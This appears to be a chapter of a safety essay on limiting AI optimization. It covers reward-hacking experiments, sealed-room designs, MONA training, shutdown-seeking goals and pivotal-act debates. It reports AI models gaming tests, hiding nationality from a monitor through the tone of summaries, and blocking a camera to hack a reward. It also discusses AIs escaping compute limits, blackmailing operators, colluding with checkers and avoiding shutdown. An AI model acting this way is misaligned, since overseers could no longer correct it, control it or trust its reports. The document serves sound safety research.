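Direct tests of satisficers, quantilizers or impact penalties on recent AI agents are hard to find. The closest evidence from 2026 comes from agents without these safeguards. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on small grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what its designers wanted.

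In the puzzle most like the broom's, the agent has to water tomatoes, but it can also move to a square where all of them appear watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points of visible reward but only 3.41 on the hidden score, where the maximum is about 15. Çağatan and Zhao consider this consistent with the model exploiting what it observes. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored 5.01 on both, so it gained nothing from tomatoes that only appeared watered, but it didn't water many either.

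The prompts gave the models the grid, their identity and the available moves but didn't explain the goal, so some of the low scores may reflect confusion. In a boat-racing puzzle, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still below the estimated maximum of about 45. Another Qwen model scored 48.42, slightly above that estimate, without being told the goal.

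Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, which widened the gap between the two scores. Entropy regularization, which rewards a model for varying its choices, did not solve the problem. This is the part of the study closest to mild optimization, but it doesn't test a quantilizer. Entropy regularization encourages variety among all available moves, whereas a quantilizer varies its choice only among plans that a trusted source might have produced.

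Taylor et al. had proposed a more direct test in 2016. Researchers would build games with bugs that a clever player could exploit, then compare methods for getting a high score without using the bugs. The tomato puzzle would suit such a test. Researchers could take a model's ordinary play as the trusted distribution, select the top fraction q by visible reward, and measure how the hidden score changes as q shrinks.

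## Proving a theorem inside a sealed episode

Becoming convinced of a research result can be easier than finding a real one, but mathematical results are hard to fake because a program can check the proof. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. A sound checker rejects an invalid proof, however persuasive it looks.

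Someone still has to state the theorem correctly. If a mathematician leaves out a condition when translating a conjecture into Lean, the checker may accept a proof of something trivial. But other mathematicians can check the statement before the search begins, which is far easier than checking a description of everything people value.

AI systems can already reach some formal targets. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof found Lean proofs for three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof with reinforcement learning rather than by retargeting an internal search. Its success is therefore good evidence that a system can work productively towards a formal proof, but weak evidence of how a retargeted search would look for one.

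### Minsky's machine

In Minsky's thought experiment, a machine turns the whole Earth into computing equipment to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed.

It seems odd at first that Minsky's machine would take over the Earth, because proving a theorem has a clear end. Unlike with the broom filling its cauldron, very little uncertainty remains once the checker accepts the proof. The machine might run a second checker in case the first has a bug, but that wouldn't take a planet's worth of computers.

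The trouble arises while the machine is still searching for a proof. Nobody knows how long the shortest proof is or whether one exists, and no general method can determine in advance whether a statement has one. The machine therefore can't rule out that a bit more computing power would be enough.

Suppose the machine tries every possible proof up to a certain length, and each extra line multiplies the number of possibilities by ten. The shortest proof is equally likely to have any length from 20 to 40 lines. A machine that can search up to 20 lines has a 1 in 21 chance of success, or about 5%. With a billion times as much computing power, it can search nine more lines, and its chance rises to 10 in 21, or about 48%.

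Each tenfold increase in computing power is therefore worth nearly 0.05 points, almost a hundred times as much as the broom's first extra bucket. A cleverer search would need less power, but it would still benefit from more as long as it couldn't yet find the proof. The checker doesn't discourage acquiring more power, because its result is the same whether a proof came from a laptop or a stolen data centre.

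However, a machine that is certain to prove an easy theorem within a second, for example that 1,009 is prime, would gain nothing from another computer. Success is equally well defined for hard and easy theorems, but only proving an easy one is plainly a bounded task in Yudkowsky's sense.

### Giving the search a budget

Developers could decide in advance how many resources the machine may use. *The advantage of not being open-ended*, a 2018 essay, argues for this with the example of a wood-cutter who has ten trees to fell. The wood-cutter should stop sharpening the axe when another minute of it would save only six seconds per tree.

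The essay applies the same reasoning to a program that has to improve a chess program and can also improve itself. It gets 10 million processor cycles to divide between the two jobs. It first has 10,000 cycles to write a proposal for dividing them, then waits for approval. Because the budget is fixed, the best division is fairly easy to calculate, so a less capable system has a reasonable chance of checking the proposal.

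A reply below the essay objected that limiting a system's resources isn't enough if its goal is open-ended. The system will search for ways around the limit, such as running a successor on another computer, exploiting a bug or changing people's minds, and its developers can only hope the search fails. The reply recommended goals that need only limited resources.

Limiting what a search can reach is different from limiting what it aims for. If the operating system cuts Minsky's machine off after 10 million cycles, the machine can reach less but would still benefit from having the Earth's computers. The cut-off would stay in place after retargeting because it isn't part of the network. However, a search trained in the open world may have already learned many ways around cut-offs.

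Developers could instead include the compute budget in the goal, for example "find the best attempt at a proof that this computer can make in 10 million cycles". Using other computers would then add nothing to the score, which limits what the search aims for. This works only if the network's concepts of "this computer" and "cycle" match the developers'. According to the essay, a system might pass part of the problem to another computer and treat the answer as data.

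### Sealing the operator in with the system

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a system that would have no use for outside resources even if it were extremely capable. They call it BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is a mathematical design that would need far too much computation to build. It uses reinforcement learning and works in episodes:

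1. An operator enters a sealed room with the computer, and the door locks.
2. The system prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
3. The system chooses its text to earn as much reward as possible in the current episode. Rewards in later episodes count for nothing.
4. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any steps that remain earn zero. A time limit ends the episode if the operator stays.
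5. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it.

The system can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the rewards for that episode are fixed. If it persuaded the operator to build it a supercomputer, the supercomputer would arrive too late to help with the current episode, and the system doesn't optimize for reward in the next one. It might still try to influence the operator inside the room.

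A sealed room is also stricter than the broom's 1 pm deadline, because the system can't affect anything outside the room until the episode ends.

The room would have to be very well sealed. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) put the operator in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and another concrete box with a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the equipment erases the computer's memory and blows up everything inside, including the operator. They consider this job much safer than coal mining. They also checked whether the operator could send signals by blocking neutrinos, but a typical person blocks only one every few years.

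### The theorem and its assumptions

The design has two gaps. The system doesn't start out knowing that outside events can't affect its reward, so it has to learn this. The reward is also a number in the computer's memory, which someone could change later. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the system's experience fits two beliefs equally well: that its reward is whatever the operator gives, and that its reward is whatever the memory holds. If it held the second belief, it might trick the operator into having someone alter the memory.

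Cohen and colleagues address this by making the system favour world-models that need little memory during an episode. Before it has any experience, each model gets a weight that shrinks with its memory use:

weight ∝ β^ℓ

Here ℓ is the number of memory cells the model needs during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens, because it then only has to track the room.

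They call a world-model benign if, in that model, the current episode's rewards don't depend on anything the system causes outside the room. Their safety theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, the system always uses a benign model) = 1

Developers can therefore bring the probability as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough. A human mentor takes over some episodes to show the system what to do, less and less often as it learns. A companion theorem shows that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

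The safety theorem needs three assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models the system considers from the start. To guarantee this, the system has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds, which is why nobody could run it.
- Any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody tampers with the computer that runs the system.

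The assumption about memory is the least certain. In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in a public leaderboard of control tasks, comparing each task's size with the width of the smallest network that did better than average on it. That network was 20 units wide for a task with two variables, and 400 and 1,600 units wide for two tasks with 24 variables, but only eight units wide for a task with three variables. They present this evidence as preliminary and suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it.

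### What the sealed room costs

The theorem guarantees good behaviour only after some unknown number of episodes. For the episodes before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the system should quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it understands the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans.

The arrangement also makes the system less useful. It can't run experiments outside the room, and it has no reason to prepare for later episodes. When a person gives the rewards, the system aims for an answer that convinces that person, which may not be correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier answer. They also consider blackmail, in which the system threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They think the threat would be weak, because the operator could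 defeat it by doing nothing after leaving.

Proofs avoid some of these drawbacks. Cohen and colleagues allow a program to give the rewards for simple tasks, and a proof checker could be that program. A convincing but invalid proof would then get no reward. Mathematicians could divide a long proof into smaller theorems and set one per episode, although they would have to choose useful theorems themselves.

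If developers retargeted a search that had learned in the open world, the sealed room would still limit what it could affect. But they would have to build the limit on its goal into the new target, such as "the checker accepts a valid proof before the door opens". If the network could represent that deadline, resources gained after it would not help the search meet the target.

However, the theorem would not apply to a retargeted network. It covers a system that learns about the world from inside the room, with a penalty on memory, whereas a retargeted network would start with a detailed model of the outside world, including how computers store their results. The network wouldn't have to infer its reward, because developers would have set the target themselves. But they would have to make sure they had aimed the search at a valid proof rather than at the memory cell that records the checker's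 verdict.

### Limiting how far ahead training looks

A related idea works on systems that people can train. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The paper's senior author, Shah, had doubted that retargeting would work.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

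ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer approves an action if it looks useful for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system combines two or more steps to earn a high reward in an unwanted way. An early step that sets up a hack gets no credit when the hack later earns reward. Farquhar and colleagues proved, in a causal model of this training, that the system has an incentive to control its present state and reward but none to control later ones.

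In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it was writing the same easy test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. The version trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. This version earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate tests that the model hadn't written.

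In a second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

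0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

After ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties from the monitor, because it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. It said a Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA version scored about 0.4, and changing the nationalities did not affect its performance.

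The third experiment used a small grid in which the system is supposed to push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the system can block the camera with one box and then push both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports neural network results from the original researchers' data and adds a small trial in which a learned model replaces the ideal overseer.

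| Training | One box, as intended | Blocked the camera and hacked | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% | 0.8% |
| MONA, ideal overseer | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MONA, learned overseer | 11.9% | 0.0% | 88.1% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety because Heath trained that network for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and it mostly failed to do anything useful.

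Approval also has to be independent of what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model finish the loan task and based approval on the result, the hack returned. The model in training learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the fixed model's decision.

### What MONA would mean for a proof

MONA makes an AI less capable, because overseers won't approve of a good plan they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because people can usually still detect and fix those systems' hacks.

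Developers may be able to avoid much of this drawback when the task is to prove a theorem, because a proof checker can verify a proof that no person understands. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as overseers can evaluate accurately, so a step could be a whole attempt at a proof. The search could then work at full strength within the attempt, while anything else, such as getting more computers, would need an overseer's approval. But MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as exploiting a bug in the checker. The attempt would also have to run on an isolated computer, because a step that long would otherwise give the AI time to do real damage.

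MONA limits what training encourages a system to pursue but doesn't block any action, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model might pursue hacks for other reasons. That makes it a poor match for retargeting. If a search was learned through ordinary training in the open world, setting its target to a proof adds none of MONA's protection. Even a network trained with MONA may be able to carry out long plans that training gave it no reason to pursue, and a new target that takes months to reach could provide that reason. A short planning horizon might survive retargeting if it is built into how the search runs, like the Sokoban network's tendency to choose short paths, but nobody has tested this.

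One result suggests that developers could combine the two methods by retargeting a search and then training it with MONA. When researchers started with a network that always blocked the camera, MONA training removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. The training might, however, alter the target the developers had just set.

### Making shutdown the goal

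In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer explores giving a system the goal of being switched off, an idea Goldstein and Robinson had also developed. In one version, shutdown is the system's main goal, and it works on something useful, such as a proof, only if it can't get itself shut down. In the other, shutdown is its only goal, and developers promise to switch it off once it has done a reasonable job.

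Either way, a weak system works on the proof because it has no better option. A machine powerful enough to take over the Earth's computers could presumably switch itself off first, with much less work. An incentive to be switched off made the broom's suspend button a problem, because the broom might trick Mickey into pressing it, but Conitzer uses the same incentive as a safety device.

His design has two sandboxes, barriers that keep a program away from other systems. The inner one is deliberately weak, with the shutdown button just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. Developers make sure that any ability they would worry about also gives the system a quick way to the button. For example, if they worry about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a web page that shuts the system down the first time it visits.

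Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous system, but the proof needs four strong assumptions. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to reach the button. Developers must test a system between those two levels before they try anything stronger. That system must press the button immediately. People must then stop building stronger systems, although they would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

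Shutdown has the cauldron's problem too, because a system can't be certain that it will be switched off successfully and might first create other AI systems to make sure. It might also choose a disastrous method, such as blowing up the world. Conitzer suggests telling it to shut down quickly and gracefully, but defining "gracefully" is hard in the same ways as defining an impact penalty. The goal therefore limits the system only if pressing the button is so quick and reliable that no other action seems worthwhile.

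The sandboxes limit what the AI can reach and would still work after retargeting, although a search from the open world might have a dangerous ability that its developers never thought to connect to the button. The shutdown goal could be part of the edit. That might help with one of Conitzer's concerns, that a goal given as an instruction has to compete with earlier training. A model trained to complete every objective might put off shutting down until it had finished its task, even if it was instructed to shut down first.

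Editing the outermost call might not remove older habits of staying on. Conitzer cites an experiment in which curiosity-driven agents learned to avoid dying in games. Dying only sent them back to the start, but the start had become too familiar to be interesting. A search with a similar habit might keep avoiding the button even after developers had made pressing it the goal.

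## Designing one decisive technology

A formal proof would be an excellent narrow target if proving some theorem could protect people from dangerous AI. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, a fellow alignment researcher, Yudkowsky said he would prioritize that research over all other research, but he knew of no such theorem. He instead proposed that developers use a powerful AI once, to engineer a technology that keeps anyone from building an AI that kills everyone, and then stop. He calls this a pivotal act. Nobody has tried one, so the evidence consists of thought experiments and arguments between researchers.

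### The case for a single feat

Yudkowsky's reasoning starts from a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Even if things go well, he expects only a few groups to have it for between three months and two years before it spreads more widely. In another conversation that month, he described a scenario in which Google DeepMind builds AGI first and a second company builds it a year later. After two years, it starts to reach less careful companies, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal the code from each other. Careful groups could decline to run their systems at full power, but he expected that someone would eventually run one that way.

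The first builders would therefore have to use their lead to stop everyone else, and Yudkowsky wanted them to pick the safest task that would achieve this. His usual example is building microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI systems. He meant it to illustrate how much power the task needs, not as a plan. Working in the open world would involve countless complications, making this task needlessly hard to make safe. He had an easier one in mind but didn't reveal it. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, suggested using the AI to build fast emulations of human brains, so that thousands of copies of the best thinkers could get to work.

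In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that an AI given the whole of human values as its target would have to want exactly what people want, because it would accept no correction afterwards. He thinks human values are far too complicated for developers to get this right on the first try. An AI that does one job and lets people stop it, without sharing all their values, looks unworkable to him too, though less so. MIRI's strategy also puts the limited system first, using it to end the danger and then taking as long as necessary to decide what kind of future people want. Near misses are another concern, since a hurried attempt at human values that came out 95% right might be much worse than an equally flawed attempt at a small engineering task.

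Some researchers think the order should be reversed. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* points out that "melt all GPUs" presupposes an AI that accepts correction, and considers teaching the AI human values more promising. One argument is that "what this agent wants" may have a short mathematical definition, whereas "without undesirable side effects" has a complicated meaning. Yudkowsky answered that learning what people want is still much harder, because the AI would need to know their preferences about situations far outside their experience, and it could fool the people it was learning from.

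That disagreement affects step one of Wentworth's procedure, because a small task doesn't necessarily have a simple representation in the network.

### Two identical strawberries

Yudkowsky's standard example of such a task is to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, on a plate without causing a catastrophe or doing anything else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell takes technology that nobody has, so the AI must be very capable. Its developers will have shown that they can direct it if it makes strawberries rather than something else, and that they can limit it if it then stops.

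The product's tiny size does little to reduce the ability the AI needs. Yudkowsky told Ngo that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine would be much the same as asking for millions, since nearly all the difficulty lies in making the first. A narrow target can limit how much a system produces but still require knowledge that would let it produce far more.

Critics complained that "nothing else" has no clear meaning, because the atoms for the strawberry have to come from somewhere and the AI's computers use energy. Defenders replied that the AI only has to avoid steering the large-scale state of the world, and that people could put all the supplies it needs in a room or, if necessary, a football stadium. One critic preferred a test in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee. Defenders replied that a much less capable robot could do this, and that anybody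 could check the result.

Another objection is that training would be unlikely to produce a mind that wants one strawberry copied and then nothing more. The planning habits that produced the first copy would probably produce a second. Retargeting partly avoids this objection because developers would write the goal into the network instead of instilling it through training. But old habits stored elsewhere could survive the edit, as they did in the maze network.

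### As a state of the physical world

The simplest version of the target describes what should be true: "On Friday at noon, two strawberries on this plate match cell for cell." As with the broom's cauldron, the search maximizes the probability that this statement is true, but with the strawberries there is much more room to raise that probability.

Suppose a strawberry has 100 million cells and the AI's copying machine has the same small chance, e, of getting each one wrong. These are invented numbers. The chance of a perfect copy is

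(1 − e)^100,000,000

| Chance of a mistake in each cell | Chance of a perfect copy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 37% |
| 1 in a billion | 90% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99.9% |

Going from the first row to the second adds more than 0.5 to the expected score, about a thousand times as much as the broom gained from its first extra bucket. If better copying takes more computers, more energy or a bigger laboratory, the search strongly favors plans that get them. Allowing a few wrong cells would weaken that incentive, but it wouldn't help if the AI had not yet found any way to copy cells.

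This version, like the broom's 1 pm deadline, doesn't cover what the AI leaves behind, which might be a machine that copies both strawberries and itself. Adding "without catastrophic side effects" brings back the difficulties with impact penalties. The network would also have to accurately represent what that phrase means for machines nobody has seen.

### As a state of one sealed region

Developers could instead describe only what should happen inside a building. One proposal uses the example of a fusion power plant, which could go up in a warehouse full of robots and parts. It assumes that the network's world-model divides into variables that have locations and that people can understand. The procedure has four steps:

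1. Draw a boundary around the region so that the inside and the outside affect each other only through variables on the boundary. Such a boundary is called a Markov blanket.
2. Describe the goal as behaviour. Water goes in, and helium and electricity come out.
3. Inside the world-model, remove the contents of the region and put in a simple program that behaves this way.
4. Search for robot actions that make the real region behave like the program.

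If y(a) is what would cross the boundary after actions a, and y* is what would cross it with the ideal program inside, the search looks for the actions that minimize

D(y(a), y*)

where D measures how different the two are.

A critic asked why the robots wouldn't just install a battery and a leaking helium balloon. Developers could rule that out by asking for more electricity than any battery in the warehouse could hold. The critic's next example, radiation, was more serious. A real reactor leaks some, and a search that considers only the warehouse will give no weight to people outside who die of radiation poisoning. Developers can add a limit on radiation, but they would have to think of it first. The critic also listed toxic chemicals, waste heat, magnetic interference, an escaped self-copying machine, and the possibility that the AI builds a second AI whose goal is to make as many fusion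 reactors as it can.

A stricter version would compare everything that crosses the boundary, including things nobody had listed. The ideal program emits no radiation, so any leak would count against a plan. But every working reactor gives off heat, and developers would need to decide how a degree of warming compares with a dose of radiation. The comparison would also have to continue after the job was finished. If it ended once the reactor started, or once the strawberries were on the plate, a machine that left through a vent an hour later would not count against the plan.

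In the proposal, the search predicts only what happens in the warehouse, so no action elsewhere can improve a plan's predicted outcome. A network that learned in the open world has a world-model that covers everything. If developers retargeted its search to the warehouse but left the planning alone, the search could still choose plans that act outside, such as persuading a supplier to send more parts or preventing the operator from cutting the power. Both would make a finished reactor more likely. Developers would also need to edit the part of the network that predicts consequences, or build a physical barrier like the concrete boxes around Cohen and colleagues' operator.

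One supporter of the idea answered the critic by proposing smaller jobs. For example, the AI would design a reactor that was likely to work, then build the auxiliary power system from a given set of parts. People and other AI models would check each piece, and this checking, rather than the boundary, would be the main protection. To keep the people alert, a separate model would slip obviously sabotaged work into the queue, as airport scanners sometimes show a digital image of a gun.

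### As a design for people to carry out

The AI could also write a document instead of building anything. Ngo suggested something similar, a general system that states plans without executing them. This removes the need for robots, but developers still have to decide what makes a document good. They could write that into a target in at least three ways.

They could ask for a document that would lead people to produce the strawberries. The search would still be aiming at the same state of the world, with people in place of robots. It would choose words for their effect on readers, so a document that hid an alarming step might score higher.

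They could ask for a document that reviewers will approve. The target would then no longer include the strawberries, and a persuasive design that didn't work would meet it as well as one that did.

Or they could ask for a design that passes a fixed computer simulation. This looks safest, because influencing readers would not help a design pass. It resembles a formal proof with a proof checker, except that a simulation of cells and machinery is only an approximation. A strong search could find a design that passes only because of a mistake in the simulation, or one that works in reality but also does something harmful that the simulation leaves out.

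With any of these targets, safety depends on the people who check the design and the people who build it. Yudkowsky considers this a small improvement at best. In a discussion with Shah, he replied that plans powerful enough to save the world are dangerous in human hands too, and that plans too weak to be dangerous achieve nothing. His example is a file with megabytes of instructions for tiny manipulators that place trillions of atoms. Nobody could work out from the file what all the instructions were for.

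The main difficulty with such a file is that the design may rely on facts its readers don't know. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the plans of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who could follow every part of the drawing and still not understand why the air comes out cold. Length is a smaller problem, since ten megabytes at 3,000 characters a page come to about 3,300 pages, which a team could get through in a few weeks.

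Shah is more hopeful. He pointed out that a plan to cause extinction has to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't notice where it leads. He thinks there is a fair chance that an AI could become useful enough to end the danger before its plans became that complicated. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagrees with Yudkowsky more sharply. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every area of research and development.

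Christiano's point seems right about whether a design works, since biologists could examine both strawberries under a microscope without knowing how the machine made them. His point is less reassuring about what else the machine does, because no single test covers that. Builders could find faults in individual components by making and testing them one at a time, but they would miss faults that appear only when the whole machine runs.

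A second AI could help with the checking, but *AGI Ruin* warns that the two might cooperate. The AI that designs the technology could hide code in the plans for a new AI that would share its gains with any checker that let it through. Both systems would need goals beyond the task for this to happen, so it is less of a worry if developers have successfully retargeted both than if retargeting left old goals in place.

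### Why the difficulty of the task matters

These problems would be much milder for an ordinary pump. Engineers can design pumps themselves, so they can compare the AI's design with their own and will recognise most of the ways it could go wrong. A moderately strong search would be enough, and it would mostly cover plans that engineers might have considered.

To do a task beyond human ability, an AI has to search through options that people haven't considered. *AGI Ruin* argues that people therefore can't foresee all of those options. If they could predict every effect of the AI's plan in advance, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field. The AI is useful because it can find strategies that people would miss, but this ability also makes its plans hard to check. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no "pivotal weak act", a task powerful enough to end the danger but easy enough for a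 harmless system.

He also argues that developers can't train a system on millions of failed attempts to build nanotechnology. They can train it on millions of simple puzzles, but both its skill and its safe behaviour then have to carry over to a much harder task.

Christiano instead expects large projects to use AI systems trained on small tasks with quick feedback, with people combining the systems' work in big, increasingly automated collaborations. The strawberry problem may suit this approach, since copying a strawberry looks like a huge number of moderately hard steps. Developers could choose the steps themselves and retarget a search at each one in turn, so that no single run would need a strategy for the whole project. They would still have to watch for harm from the combined steps, as with a quantilizer that takes nine selective steps in a row. If nobody knows how to divide the problem,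 developers would also need a strong search to divide it.

Christiano also thinks AI will be very useful, including for making AI safe, well before it is catastrophically dangerous. He expects earlier systems to have transformed research or caused more ordinary disasters by the time any system can design nanotechnology. If so, the first builders would never face the situation Yudkowsky describes, in which they have to complete one enormous task to get from a harmless system to a safe world.

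### Leaving out abilities the task doesn't need

If the task needs a strong search, developers could at least make it strong in as few areas as possible. Yudkowsky lists one such limit, behaviorism, which prevents the AI from modelling other minds in more detail than its developers have approved. Copying strawberries takes a lot of biology and chemistry but very little psychology. An AI that can't predict its reviewers can't plan to deceive them, so behaviorism would work well with a target that asks only for a design. This limit also explains why Yudkowsky would rather ask an AI to engineer nanotechnology than to "solve alignment for us", which he thinks would involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail.

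The main obstacle is that abilities overlap. Yudkowsky compares this to a system that drives red cars. Developers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't make it excellent at driving red cars and incapable of driving blue ones, because both take the same skill. A system that plans by comparing expected scores may also have no separate part for "drive" or "emotion", so others' suggestion of leaving these out to keep an AI from becoming ambitious may not work.

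Retargeting an AI's search is equivalent to making the AI refuse other tasks. A search aimed at strawberries isn't directed at anything else, but it keeps the ability to do other tasks, and would use it if developers made a mistake in the edit.

Another approach is to limit the AI's attention, meaning how much earlier material it can take into account, and to raise the limit slowly, only until the AI can do the task. Yudkowsky considers this a sensible precaution but doubts it would be enough. Information about earlier events can get past the limit if it has left any trace in the AI's internal state or in the material it is reading. The AI may also be able to handle more material than the limit used in training. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then handle about 4,000.

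Ngo thought training might produce such limits without anyone imposing them. An AI that practises only on experiments lasting hours or days may excel at those but lose track of what it is doing after a week. He also argued that people seek power partly because evolution rewarded it, and that an AI trained on scientific problems would have had far less practice at seeking power. Yudkowsky replied that good scientific work draws on the same deep methods as other ways of achieving goals, so people who don't know those methods will underestimate how much else an AI can do once it has learned them. Ngo answered that ignorance can also lead to the opposite mistake, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together.

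Yudkowsky and Ngo both pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yudkowsky thought it showed that one simple design can acquire many abilities at once, while Ngo thought it showed that a system can reason fairly well while hardly pursuing goals at all. Ngo's hope seems less relevant to retargeting, because a network without a general ability to pursue goals would be hard to retarget, and a network with that ability already uses the same planning for many purposes.

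### Does anyone need a decisive act?

Critch objects to the plan whether or not the engineering works. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argued that merely intending to shut down other AI projects by force does damage. A laboratory with that intention would have to hire people willing to sabotage competitors. Other institutions would stop trusting it, and its own staff might stop trusting each other. Rival laboratories would hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their own safety and take bigger risks to finish first.

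He agrees that the world may need ways to disable a runaway AI, but thinks AI companies are the wrong ones to build them. Companies will develop surprising abilities well before AGI, and they can show these to influential outsiders, who can help bring in regulation.

Wentworth disagreed and replied in the comments that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though its risk is easier to understand than AI's and far less money is at stake. He thought a plan to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for how rivals would react, but he gave no calculation. Critch, who gave none either, thought this comparison still neglected the harm that comes from intending to act alone.

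In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch gave an "AI immune system" as an example of what many institutions might do together. Different states and companies would build parts of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that seem to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky answered that this sounds less frightening than his own example, burning all GPUs, only because it is vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had picked his example to be frank about how frightening such actions are.

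Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. In his view, well-behaved AI systems can gradually lower the risk by speeding up safety research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and taking up opportunities that a hostile AI would have used to grow. He also warns that any laboratory strong enough to restrict the world's computers could impose whatever else it liked. Governments would see that as a threat to their existence and respond accordingly. This danger would remain even if the AI did exactly what its developers asked, because giving the AI a narrow target doesn't limit what the owners of the result can do with it.

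The discussion of Critch's first essay also exposed a problem with the usual example, an AI that melts every GPU. One commenter said that governments would then treat the developers as enemies and rebuild the chip factories. Another agreed that melting the existing GPUs would not be enough, and said that something would have to keep people from making new ones. This commenter gave the example of a swarm of tiny machines that destroy GPUs and are very hard to get rid of, but didn't offer it as a realistic plan.

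That job covers the whole planet and never ends, so it doesn't meet Yudkowsky's own definition of a bounded task. Designing a device for the job comes much closer, but only if people, not the AI, decide where and for how long to use it.

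## Alignment research as the target

A technology that kept everyone from building dangerous AI would give people more time, but they would still have to work out how to build safe AI. A more direct plan is to have AI do that research. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, an essay on the plan's difficulties, describes it as the main plan of many AI companies.

A search compares plans by how well each would meet some condition. The term "alignment research" names a field without specifying such a condition, so developers who wanted to retarget a search to it would have to choose one. Their choice would affect when the work ends, what extra computing power could be used for, and how the search could meet the condition without helping anyone.

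The evidence consists of two sets of experiments from 2026 and arguments between researchers. The AI agents in the experiments followed written instructions, and nobody edited their internal goals.

### A less ambitious first goal

Jan Leike's *Alignment MVP* (2022), written while he was working on alignment at OpenAI, argues for building an AI system that is aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, then using it to help align more capable systems. Leike thought people might not be able to find a complete solution by themselves. "MVP" stands for "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

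Such a system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work much faster and try many ideas in parallel. It also wouldn't need access to the open internet or any way to act in the physical world. Leike didn't require it to share everything it knew, as long as it sometimes said something helpful.

Leike's argument depends on ideas being easier to check than to produce. He finds it much easier to judge an alignment idea than to come up with one, so he asked how good the best of 100, or even a million, ideas from a future language model would be. If people can recognise a good proposal, perhaps with help from AI systems they trust, existing methods of training on human feedback might be enough. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he also claimed that checking is easier than producing in academic research generally, including alignment research.

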